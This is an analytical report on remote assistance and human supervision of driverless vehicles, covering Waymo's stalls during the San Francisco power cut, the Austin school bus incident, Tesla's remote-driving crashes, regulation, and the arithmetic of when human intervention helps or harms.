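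Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. However, requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog.

Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the state regulator. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

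Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be a count of stops, since only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car.

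The delays also affected people who were not using the service. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, at a conference with the regulator in January.

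Even a rare surge like this can cause most of the requests a team misses. Suppose the load on the same 20 supervisors is 10 for 99% of the time and 30 for the remaining 1%. They would miss about 1.3% of requests overall, compared with 0.2% if the same requests had arrived at a steady rate. The surge would account for roughly six in seven of the missed requests. The Californian simulation could not show this because it reconstructed a single ordinary weekday. The study suggests that later work could look at days with unusual traffic.

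### Vehicles that can wait

If no remote assistant is free when a Waymo car needs help at a junction where the traffic lights are out, the car waits. The model counts a merging vehicle with no free supervisor as unsupervised, because a merge can't be delayed. The two cases need different calculations. An unsupervised merge may cause a crash at motorway speed, while a queue of stationary cars blocks the road.

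The table compares them for a team of 20 who spend 30 seconds on each request.

| Load | Vehicles that can't wait: share that find nobody free | Vehicles that queue: average wait for those that have to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19% | 3 seconds |
| 15 | 4.6% | 6 seconds |
| 19 | 13% | 30 seconds |
| 30 | 38% | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

Queuing works well until the load comes close to the size of the team. Once the load exceeds the team's size, the queue grows every minute. At a load of 30, for example, 60 requests arrive each minute and the team answers 40, so after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting and the newest will wait five minutes. The queue would eventually level off because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

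A stationary car can also create work for others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that still can't move because the car in front is also waiting. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suggests they can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

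A car's level of automation also depends partly on what it does while it waits. Smith argues that a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting would be Level 4. If it stops in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it may be better described as Level 3. Aurora told the Senate that if no assistant responds, its lorry will manoeuvre safely, for example by pulling off the freeway. That protects other road users as long as there is somewhere to pull off, which a city junction does not always have.

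Requests can queue for an assistant only while the connection works. If a power cut also takes out the mobile network, every request fails at once, however many assistants are on duty. A car therefore needs a safe way to respond when it gets no reply.

### What Waymo's staffing figures show

Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The assistants respond to requests, and the car can reject their advice. Half are in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 are available for routine questions.

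This ratio rules out continuous remote driving, since 70 people can help at most 2.3% of the fleet at once. The website Human Progress published an argument that the ratio also proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input, but it is compatible with quite frequent help. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week. If they requested help every five miles and each request took 30 seconds, about 40 of the 70 assistants would be busy at any time on average.

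A request every five miles is plausible. Hickert and colleagues cite a press report that Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. A car averaging 15 mph in a city would therefore make a request every 10 to 20 minutes. If each request took 30 seconds to handle, a team of 20 supervisors could cover 200 to 400 such cars, or 10 to 20 per supervisor, while missing no more than 0.19% of requests.

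No one outside Waymo can calculate how much spare capacity it has. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that he asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene and all of them refused to say. At a city hearing in March 2026, two weeks after publishing its worldwide figures, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet or to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

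The San Francisco figures suggest that the number of assistants was not the whole problem. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the checks would have occupied only about five assistants on average between noon and 11 pm. If half of the crossings had fallen within a single hour, they would have occupied 29 assistants during that hour. Waymo may have had fewer than 70 assistants in December, and they also served other cities, but this workload alone would not obviously have overwhelmed them. Checks may have taken much longer in jammed streets, or the requests may have come in sharper bursts. Poor sorting of the kind Smith describes is another possibility.

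Koopman also called the jam an "operational management failure", telling Fortune (2025) that it did not appear to come from a software fault in the cars.

### Why a fixed ratio is a poor safeguard

According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, though they have since loosened the rule. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it limits the number of cars per operator rather than the operators' workload. Suppose each car needs 30 seconds of help once an hour. A team of 20 can then cover 1,200 cars, or 60 each, with an average of 10 operators busy at a time. If a power cut makes every car request help every five minutes, the same team can cover only 100 cars, or five each, at the same workload. A limit of 60 cars per operator would be far too high during the power cut, while a limit of five would waste most of the team's time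 on normal days.

A company can do more by making requests less likely to coincide. Hickert and colleagues conclude from their model that preventing the need for supervision is more effective than adding supervisors, and Waymo took a similar approach after the power cut. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars have more context and request fewer confirmations. Its staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise.

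Requiring fewer confirmations shortens queues but also reduces human checks on the car's decisions at a dark junction. Waymo describes the original checks as a precaution from its early deployment. The safety of dropping many of them depends on how often an assistant's answer changed what the car was about to do, and Waymo has not published that figure either.

Regulators have examined the matter mainly by reviewing documents. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the San Francisco power cut showed a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo about its procedures for protecting riders during operational disruptions. It approved Waymo's expansion within the state on 14 August, according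 to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, and cited the power cut. The commission's staff ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles oversees whether the cars can drive safely on public roads.

A more useful requirement would cover the worst hour. The operator would have to report how long vehicles wait for an answer when requests surge, and start withdrawing vehicles before the load reaches the size of the team. In the example with 20 assistants and a load of 30, removing a third of the cars would cut the load to 20, which still leaves the team no spare capacity. Removing half would cut it to 15, and new requests would again wait only seconds once the team had cleared the backlog. But a car returning to a depot must still cross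 dark junctions and may send a request at each one, so withdrawal must begin while assistants are still free to answer.

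## When do remote humans cause the error?

Remote humans cause errors when they give a correctly stopped car a wrong answer that lets it move, or when they drive a car whose surroundings they cannot see well. Both have happened in the United States since mid-2025, but nobody outside the companies can tell how often.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car was heading east on an undivided street in Austin, Texas. A school bus going west had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

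A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which draws on video of the scene. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, as did the car behind it. There was no crash.

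This looks like a false intervention because the car had behaved correctly until a human answered, but whether it was one depends on what the car would have done without the answer. The assistant's answer led to the violation if the car would otherwise have waited for the stop arms to fold back, but it made less difference if the car would soon have moved off anyway, as Waymo's cars had done at other buses the previous autumn.

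The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the investigation will likely take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

### The software had already failed at school buses

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months because of a software fault. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 of its automated driving systems and does not mention remote assistants.

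Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while it was still loading.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. It installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December.

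The assistant in Novi gave the wrong answer eight weeks after the last car received the fix. Other cars also passed buses after the fix. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. By late January, CBS News had counted two dozen or more, at least four of them since the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported nine more in Atlanta since May 2025. Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

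On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. That doesn't match the early Austin counts, in which most incidents came before the end of November. NHTSA may know of many later incidents, or it may count incidents differently. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

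Waymo says that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* cites a rough estimate that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many violations as human drivers. Testing either claim requires knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars have encountered, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for that number. Violations are also easier to count in Austin, where the buses carry enforcement cameras, than in Atlanta, where someone has to notice them.

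It is not public how many of the other incidents involved an assistant. Nearly six weeks before the Novi assistant's answer, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria by which a car or an assistant decides that the car may proceed. It also requested video of any assistance session in an incident, and documents on how Waymo changes the assistants' interface.

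### How one answer replaced a cautious stop

The prompt combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that it was some other vehicle or that it was a school bus with its signals off. An assistant who could not see any lights might also have answered "No". Asking the questions separately and offering "can't tell" as an answer would have distinguished these cases. The NTSB has not published the answer choices the assistant had.

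The assistant's view may also have been poor. The bus was on the far side of the road, and three cars had driven between it and the Waymo car. A flashing light is dark for part of each cycle, so a brief look can miss it. The other traffic was also misleading, because four drivers had just treated the bus as if its signals were off. These are only possible explanations, because the NTSB has not reported what was on the assistant's screen.

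Time pressure is another possible cause. A typical session lasts a few seconds, according to the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen, and an assistant presumably knows that a waiting car may be blocking a traffic lane. But nobody has published how long this assistant took to answer, or how many other requests were waiting.

Two other explanations are less likely. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Only Waymo staff abroad may work without a US licence, and this assistant was in Michigan. The connection delay is usually a fraction of a second, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so even a slightly old picture should have shown them.

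The car itself was the last safeguard, since it could have stayed where it was. All seven companies that Markey questioned told him that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when the car has better information than the assistant, for example when its sensors detect a pedestrian on the path the assistant suggests. This safeguard is harder to rely on when the car has requested help because its own information is uncertain.

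We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much doubt remains after an assistant answers. Suppose the car calculates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has published neither.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|
| The car's sensors alone | 90% |
| One "No" | 16% |
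| Two independent "No" answers | 0.4% |

After one "No", there is still about a one in six chance that children are boarding. If the car always drove on after a "No", even a 98% reliable assistant would be a poor safeguard. A second assistant watching the same obstructed video could easily repeat the mistake, so the last row is a best case.

A wrong "No" from the assistant is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes". A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait longer than necessary, while a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing. A car could therefore accept a single answer as a reason to stay stopped, but require more evidence before moving. At a school bus, it could wait until its own sensors detected that the stop arms had folded back.

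The same problem can arise wherever an assistant's job is to authorise exceptions. May Mobility, which operates driverless shuttles, told Markey in a letter collected with Aurora's that its assistants suggest or approve driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. The company says that the vehicle must validate every suggestion, but an assistant who wrongly suggests or approves such a choice still removes one of the limits on what the vehicle does.

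### When the remote human drives

Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car. According to Futurism, Tesla told Markey that they may take direct control at up to 10 mph as a "final escalation maneuver" after trying everything else. The purpose is to move a car quickly out of a compromising position.

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote driver was in control. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* uses Tesla's filings with NHTSA to describe them.

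| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What happened under remote control | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | It would not move forward | It turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor wanted help with navigation | It hit a temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | It had stopped on a dead-end road | It entered a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

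The Houston crash caused minor damage and no injuries. Tesla's report of it was the first of the company's 22 filings to list the operator as remote.

Engadget reports that both Austin cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. Two people were therefore supervising each car, but neither prevented its crash. The monitors may have assumed that the remote driver could see the obstacle, or they may have had too little time to react. The published descriptions do not include enough detail to tell.

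Crash reports include only the remote interventions that went wrong, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision would be true of any company. Three crashes would be a rate of 3% if Tesla's staff had driven remotely 100 times, or 0.03% if they had done so 10,000 times. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because Tesla treats the number of times its staff have driven remotely as a trade secret.

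A crash rate for remote driving would also need a fair comparison, because remote drivers take over cars that are already stuck, often next to kerbs, barriers or slopes, where even a driver in the car might scrape something. The fair comparison is with sending an employee to move the car, which leaves it in the way for longer.

Waymo keeps its staff further from the controls. The company wrote in its letter to Markey, which Electrek quotes, that it has not used remote driving. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped car. The team can prompt the car to leave a traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says the team has used this function only in training.

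The lower limit reduces the damage a mistake can do. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a car that hits a barricade at 9 mph has about 20 times as much energy as the same car at 2 mph. But a car moving at 2 mph takes longer to get out of the way of a fire engine.

### How far a car travels during the delay

At 10 mph, a car covers about 4.5 metres a second. If an image from the car takes 250 milliseconds to reach the remote driver, the car travels 1.1 metres in that time. If the driver's command takes as long to come back, the car travels another 1.1 metres before it responds.

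If the driver takes one second to react and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², a driver on board would stop it in 5.9 metres, while a remote driver with the added delay would need 8.1 metres. The extra 2.2 metres could be enough to carry the car over a kerb and into a fence.

Markey asked the seven companies about their delays. The distances in this table are for a car moving at 10 mph.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 10 mph |
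|---|---|---|
| Waymo, centres in the US | 150 ms | 0.7 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 1.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.9 m |
| Motional, from car to operator | 300 ms | 1.3 m |
| Motional, from operator to car | 80 ms | 0.4 m |
| May Mobility, average | 100 to 140 ms | 0.4 to 0.6 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 2.2 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 1.5 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Unknown |

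The missing data in the last row matters most for Tesla, because its staff can drive the cars remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Tesla did not give its average or worst-case delay. Aurora's lorries are designed so that nobody can steer or brake them remotely.

Delay probably doesn't explain all of Tesla's crashes. At 2 mph, the Houston car would have moved only 22 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, and Tesla described the stump as hidden. A person walking around the car might have found it. In the two Austin crashes, the car would have moved about a metre during a delay of that length in each direction of the link. That could matter in a tight turn, but a poor view of the kerb or barricade could have caused the same crashes without any delay.

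When a remote assistant only advises the car, the network delay is short compared with the seconds the assistant takes to read the question, look at the scene and answer. A correct answer can become wrong before the car acts on it. If an assistant confirms that a crossing is clear and a child steps out two seconds later, only the car can respond in time. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk, but the car's sensors would still have to detect the conflict.

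No research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous, according to Markey's office. A single limit would be hard to set because the amount depends on what the assistant is asked. For example, a quarter-second delay makes no difference when an assistant is judging whether a road closure will last all day.

### Where remote people help

Eleven days after the Austin error, an assistant at the same centre in Novi helped after a collision in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school when a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between two stopped vehicles. The car braked but hit her, at under 6 mph according to Waymo. The girl reported minor injuries.

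According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The collision happened too quickly for any remote person to prevent it. Afterwards there was time to act, and someone had to speak to the emergency services and choose where the car should wait.

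Companies mostly justify remote assistance by pointing to unusual situations. Aurora compares its assistants to the dispatchers who support human lorry drivers, and gives an unusual road closure as an example of where human judgement helps. Elektroniktidningen reports that the questions Waymo's assistants answer range from whether the cabin is clean to whether the car may pass an emergency vehicle. The effects of a wrong answer could therefore range from annoying the next passenger to delaying an ambulance.

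According to the same report, a Waymo car that requests help usually solves the problem before anyone answers. If so, many requests are precautions, and counting them overstates how much the cars depend on people. But Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Wired, as Futurism reports, that the companies keep these operations hidden because the figures would show how limited the systems are.

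Better data could show which view is more accurate. Aurora told Markey only that the frequency of remote assistance varies. May Mobility objected that the numbers could be misleading because its rate changes quickly as the technology improves and companies measure it differently. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies on their current figures, but a regulator could remove much of the problem by defining what counts as a session.

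Markey also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, but that figure would not show how many changes were improvements. Companies would have to review a sample of sessions and judge whether each answer was correct. Aurora already records every session, reviews the recordings to improve its product and policies, and runs a safety analysis if a crash occurs during a session. Publishing the share of wrong answers would therefore mainly require more disclosure rather than new equipment.

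### What regulators now require

No federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States. Markey published his findings in March 2026 and asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations, as Axios reported. He is also working on a bill that would require companies to disclose how often their staff step in. In his report, he objects that Waymo's assistants abroad need only a local driving licence. Waymo replies that it checks every assistant's driving history and criminal record and tests them for drugs.

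On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders", according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The agency described vehicles driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. It told developers to prioritize fixing these problems and said it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

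A House bill, H.R. 10033, would go further by requiring a 24-hour emergency hotline and a final NHTSA rule within two years. Congress is unlikely to act on it this session.

California already has binding rules. Since 1 July 2026, companies with driverless cars there have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote operator. They must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official message. On 30 September, the governor signed Senate Bill 1246, which keeps these duties and adds others from 1 July 2028.

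| Subject | What SB 1246 requires |
|---|---|
| Remote drivers | They must be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California |
| Communications | Enough capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions |
| Local technicians | The company must send one immediately when, for example, a car is stuck or blocks emergency access |
| Fleetwide failures | The company must immediately tell affected local authorities where its cars are and what condition they are in |
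| Blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes | A civil penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle |
| Records | Quarterly reports to the state, which publishes a summary for each company |

The local technicians may do the most for safety, because they can move a car by hand when the remote link or the remote person fails. The capacity rule addresses surges like the one during the San Francisco power cut, but a connection helps little if no assistant is free to answer.

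The rule on location and licences applies to remote drivers, so it would probably not cover assistants who only advise. Even if it did, it would not have prevented the Austin error, since that assistant was in Michigan. Training and prompt design probably matter more than where the assistant works.

The quarterly records will cover crashes, stuck vehicles, obstructions and technicians' response times. The published summary of the law does not list the number of remote sessions or the share of remote humans' answers that were wrong. California could therefore know how often a car blocked a fire engine but not how often a remote human had told the car to drive on.

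## Should a driver be treated as a backup or as a hazard?

A driver is a useful backup for automation that makes fairly frequent, visible mistakes, but can be a hazard when the automation rarely makes any. For example, a driver who presses the accelerator can set a correctly stopped car moving, as can a remote assistant who gives a wrong answer. Designers and lawmakers must therefore decide how much authority to leave with the driver, and most current rules treat the driver as both a backup and a hazard.

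### The case for keeping a backup

Engineers can test software only in situations they have recorded or imagined. A driver who has never seen a mattress fall off a van still knows that the mattress may slide and that the van may stop. The software may misclassify the mattress or fail to detect it.

Software also can't report a fault it has not detected, but a person can see that the car is heading for something. In the Volvo experiments in which the car did not brake, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle. The other 21 crashed, which is a warning about relying on supervisors, but there would have been 76 crashes without them.

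A driver improves safety most when their failures have different causes from the car's. Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, and an attentive driver misses one in ten of those. Together they miss one in 10,000. If a fifth of the camera's misses happen in low sun, and the driver misses half of those and one in ten of the rest, the combined rate rises to about one in 5,600. The driver still catches 82% of what the camera misses.

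People are also fairly good at driving. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had one police-reported crash about every 250,000 miles. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, alert driver presumably does better.

### The case against relying on one

Drivers drink, fall asleep and read their phones, and automation gives them more opportunity to do so. Bocharov (2021) identifies two main risks with driver support. If the system is poor, the driver has to keep intervening to prevent disaster, and if it is good, the driver stops supervising properly. Improving a poor system therefore reduces the first risk but increases the second. There may be no intermediate level of quality at which an ordinary driver supervises well.

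Drivers also override automation that is working. In the Federal Highway Administration's merging study, participants took over from the Level 3 car in about a third of merges, and some of these takeovers were probably unnecessary. In Tempe, Uber left out emergency braking in part because it had a test driver, so having a backup weakened the system even before the driver failed.

Keeping the worst drivers off the road would not prevent most crashes. In *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse (2022) describes how road safety researchers spent decades trying to identify "accident prone" drivers. She cites an Israeli study of about half a million crashes between 1983 and 2004, in which drivers with three or more crashes accounted for less than 5%. Most crashes involve people with no such record, and manufacturers expect these same people to supervise automation.

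### What the 94% figure counts

NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) warns against reading its 94% figure as the share of crashes that drivers cause, but supporters of the hazard view often cite it that way.

NHTSA's investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles between July 2005 and December 2007. They chose one "critical reason" for nearly every crash, and NHTSA weighted the sample to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide.

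| Critical reason | Estimated crashes | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver failed to recognise the hazard (inattention, distraction, poor lookout) | 845,000 | 39% |
| Driver made a poor decision (too fast, misjudged a gap) | 684,000 | 31% |
| Driver controlled the car badly (overcorrection, poor steering) | 210,000 | 10% |
| Driver was asleep or otherwise not performing | 145,000 | 7% |
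| Other driver error | 162,000 | 7% |
| Vehicle | 44,000 | 2% |
| Road or weather | 52,000 | 2% |
| Unknown | 47,000 | 2% |

NHTSA defines the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, often the last failure in a chain. It adds that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault.

Suppose a driver at the blind bend glances at the radio and hits the broken-down car. An investigator would record a recognition error, but the crash also depended on the breakdown, the missing shoulder, the blocked view, and the lack of a warning. Changing any one of these might have prevented it. The shares in the table add up to 100% only because investigators assigned each crash a single critical reason. If they had counted every contributing cause, the total would be far higher.

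The person controlling the car usually has the last chance to avoid a crash, so the last failure is usually theirs. If software drove every car, a similar survey would assign most critical reasons to vehicles, even if crashes were much rarer. The survey also counts only crashes, so it leaves out every case in which a driver noticed a hazard in time.

The figure for vehicles is also weak. Investigators did not inspect the vehicles in detail and mostly relied on what they could see from outside, such as worn tyres. Written testimony to Maine's legislature nevertheless cited the 94% and 2% figures to argue that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer.

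The survey does support the narrower claim that automation could prevent many of the crashes in which the last failure was sleep, a failure of recognition or a similar lapse, provided that it detects the hazard itself. These made up about 45% of crashes, and software doesn't get sleepy or look at a phone. Automation would prevent crashes due to poor decisions only if manufacturers programmed it to drive more cautiously than people do.

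### When intervention helps

A simple test can compare the errors a supervisor corrects with the ones they add. Let p be the chance that the automation errs in a given situation, r the chance that the human corrects the error, and q the chance that the human makes the outcome worse when the automation was right. If every error does the same harm, supervision helps only when:

p·r > (1 − p)·q

The left side is the share of situations in which the human prevents harm, and the right side is the share in which the human causes it. If p is 1 in 10,000 and r is 0.9, q must stay below about 1 in 11,000. A driver who makes things worse in one situation in 5,000 would then do more harm than good, despite correcting nine errors out of ten.

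The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative. The next table assumes that a car meets ten such situations per mile, that its owner drives 12,000 miles a year, and that errors become harder to catch as they become rarer.

| Chance of an automation error (p) | Average time between errors | Share the driver corrects (r) | False interventions must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 days | 0.9 | 1 in 1,100 |
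| 1 in 10,000 | 1 month | 0.9 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 months | 0.7 | 1 in 143,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8 years | 0.5 | 1 in 2 million |

In the last row, the driver has to stay ready for eight years between errors and almost never step in wrongly. Even if r stayed at 0.9, the limit on false interventions would be about 1 in 1.1 million.

Most needless interventions are harmless and do not count towards q. Braking lightly on an empty road, for example, delays the car by only a second or two. The limit also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an uncorrected error does 50 times as much harm on average as a false intervention, the limit in the second row relaxes from 1 in 11,000 to about 1 in 220. At a school bus, a false intervention could be the more harmful mistake, because it might put a child at risk.

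The two human error rates are also linked, because a driver who is quicker to step in catches more errors but interferes more often. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. A nervous driver corrects 95% of errors but makes things worse in one situation in 1,000. Over 10,000 situations, this driver prevents about one error and adds ten. A patient driver who corrects only 72%, as in the Volvo experiments, but makes things worse in one situation in 100,000 prevents about seven times as many errors as they add. Telling drivers to intervene whenever in doubt could therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

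Finally, the test assumes p is fixed, but designers may accept a higher p because a human is watching. A supervisor who corrects 90% of errors leaves 10% uncorrected, so if the designers let the error rate rise more than tenfold, the supervised car is worse than a carefully designed car with no supervisor, even if the person never intervenes wrongly. If the supervisor corrects only 72%, a rise of more than 3.6-fold has the same result.

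Nobody has measured q on public roads, because that would require replays of takeovers that companies rarely share.

### How engineers take credit for the driver

ISO 26262 is the international standard for dangerous faults in vehicle electronics. As Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety*, explain, it rates the risk of a hazard as a function of three things:

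R = F(f, C, S)

Here, f is how often the hazardous event occurs, S is the severity of the harm, and C is controllability, the ability of the people at risk to react correctly and in time. A driver can easily handle a cruise control failure by pressing the accelerator, but there is little anyone can do if the steering locks in a bend. A fault that most drivers can handle gets a lower risk rating, which allows the manufacturer to develop the affected part less rigorously.

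This method's calculation treats the driver as a backup. Monkhouse and colleagues trace controllability to British guidelines from the 1990s, when embedded electronics mostly controlled functions such as the engine. Those guidelines assumed that the driver was always part of the control loop and therefore aware of the situation, which is reasonable when the driver is steering but not when the driver is reading.

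Under the standard's guidance, an event belongs in the worst class if fewer than 90% of drivers could be expected to avoid harm. Suppose 95% of alert drivers can avoid harm when a fault occurs, but drivers are inattentive 15% of the time, and only 20% of inattentive drivers can avoid it. Overall, about 84% of drivers would avoid harm, so the event belongs in the worst class, although a test with only alert drivers would put it in a better one.

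ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. The car in the Volvo experiments was not malfunctioning when it failed to brake for the garbage bag, because it was not designed to detect objects on the road. A newer standard, ISO 21448 ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, such as low sun, and for reasonably foreseeable misuse. They therefore treat the driver as a possible source of danger. For example, an engineer has to consider that someone may hang a weight on the steering wheel to defeat a hands-on check, and so cannot safely assume that the driver will be holding the wheel.

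Monkhouse and colleagues point out that the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 suggested using the risk scheme from ISO 26262. An analyst could then list a sleeping driver as foreseeable misuse and still assume an alert driver when rating controllability. The safest way to avoid this contradiction is to rate controllability by how drivers will behave after months of automated driving.

### Hazards that come from sharing control

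Some dangers arise only because a person and a machine are both driving. Monkhouse and colleagues built a model to help engineers find these dangers. It divides driving into three levels. Strategic decisions, such as choosing the route, take minutes or longer. Manoeuvring decisions, such as when to pull out at a junction, take a few seconds. Control is the continuous work of steering and braking.

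The first version of the model split the driver's box in an older diagram into a human half and a machine half. This made the diagram more complicated, but it also showed that a person and a machine perceive the same road very differently. The final model therefore represents what each perceives, how that updates its picture of the scene, and what information arrives from other vehicles, the roadside and the cloud.

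The conflict at the blind bend arises because the car and the driver have different information. The car brakes for a vehicle that the driver can't see. An engineer who looks only for broken parts would miss this hazard.

In her thesis, Monkhouse combines the model with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which the analyst lists each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Applied to the blind bend, the method might produce the following.

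| Problem with the action | By the driver | By the car |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Leaves the braking to a car that has not received the warning | Leaves the braking to a driver who expects the car to do it |
| Given when unsafe | Accelerates because the road looks empty | Brakes hard for a hazard that has gone |
| Too early or too late | Starts steering before understanding the scene | Issues the takeover request in the middle of the bend |
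| Ends too soon | Lets go of the wheel before the automation is back on | Stops braking because the driver touches the accelerator |

A display that always shows who is braking would help with the problem in the first row, and requiring a minimum force on the accelerator would help with the one in the last row.

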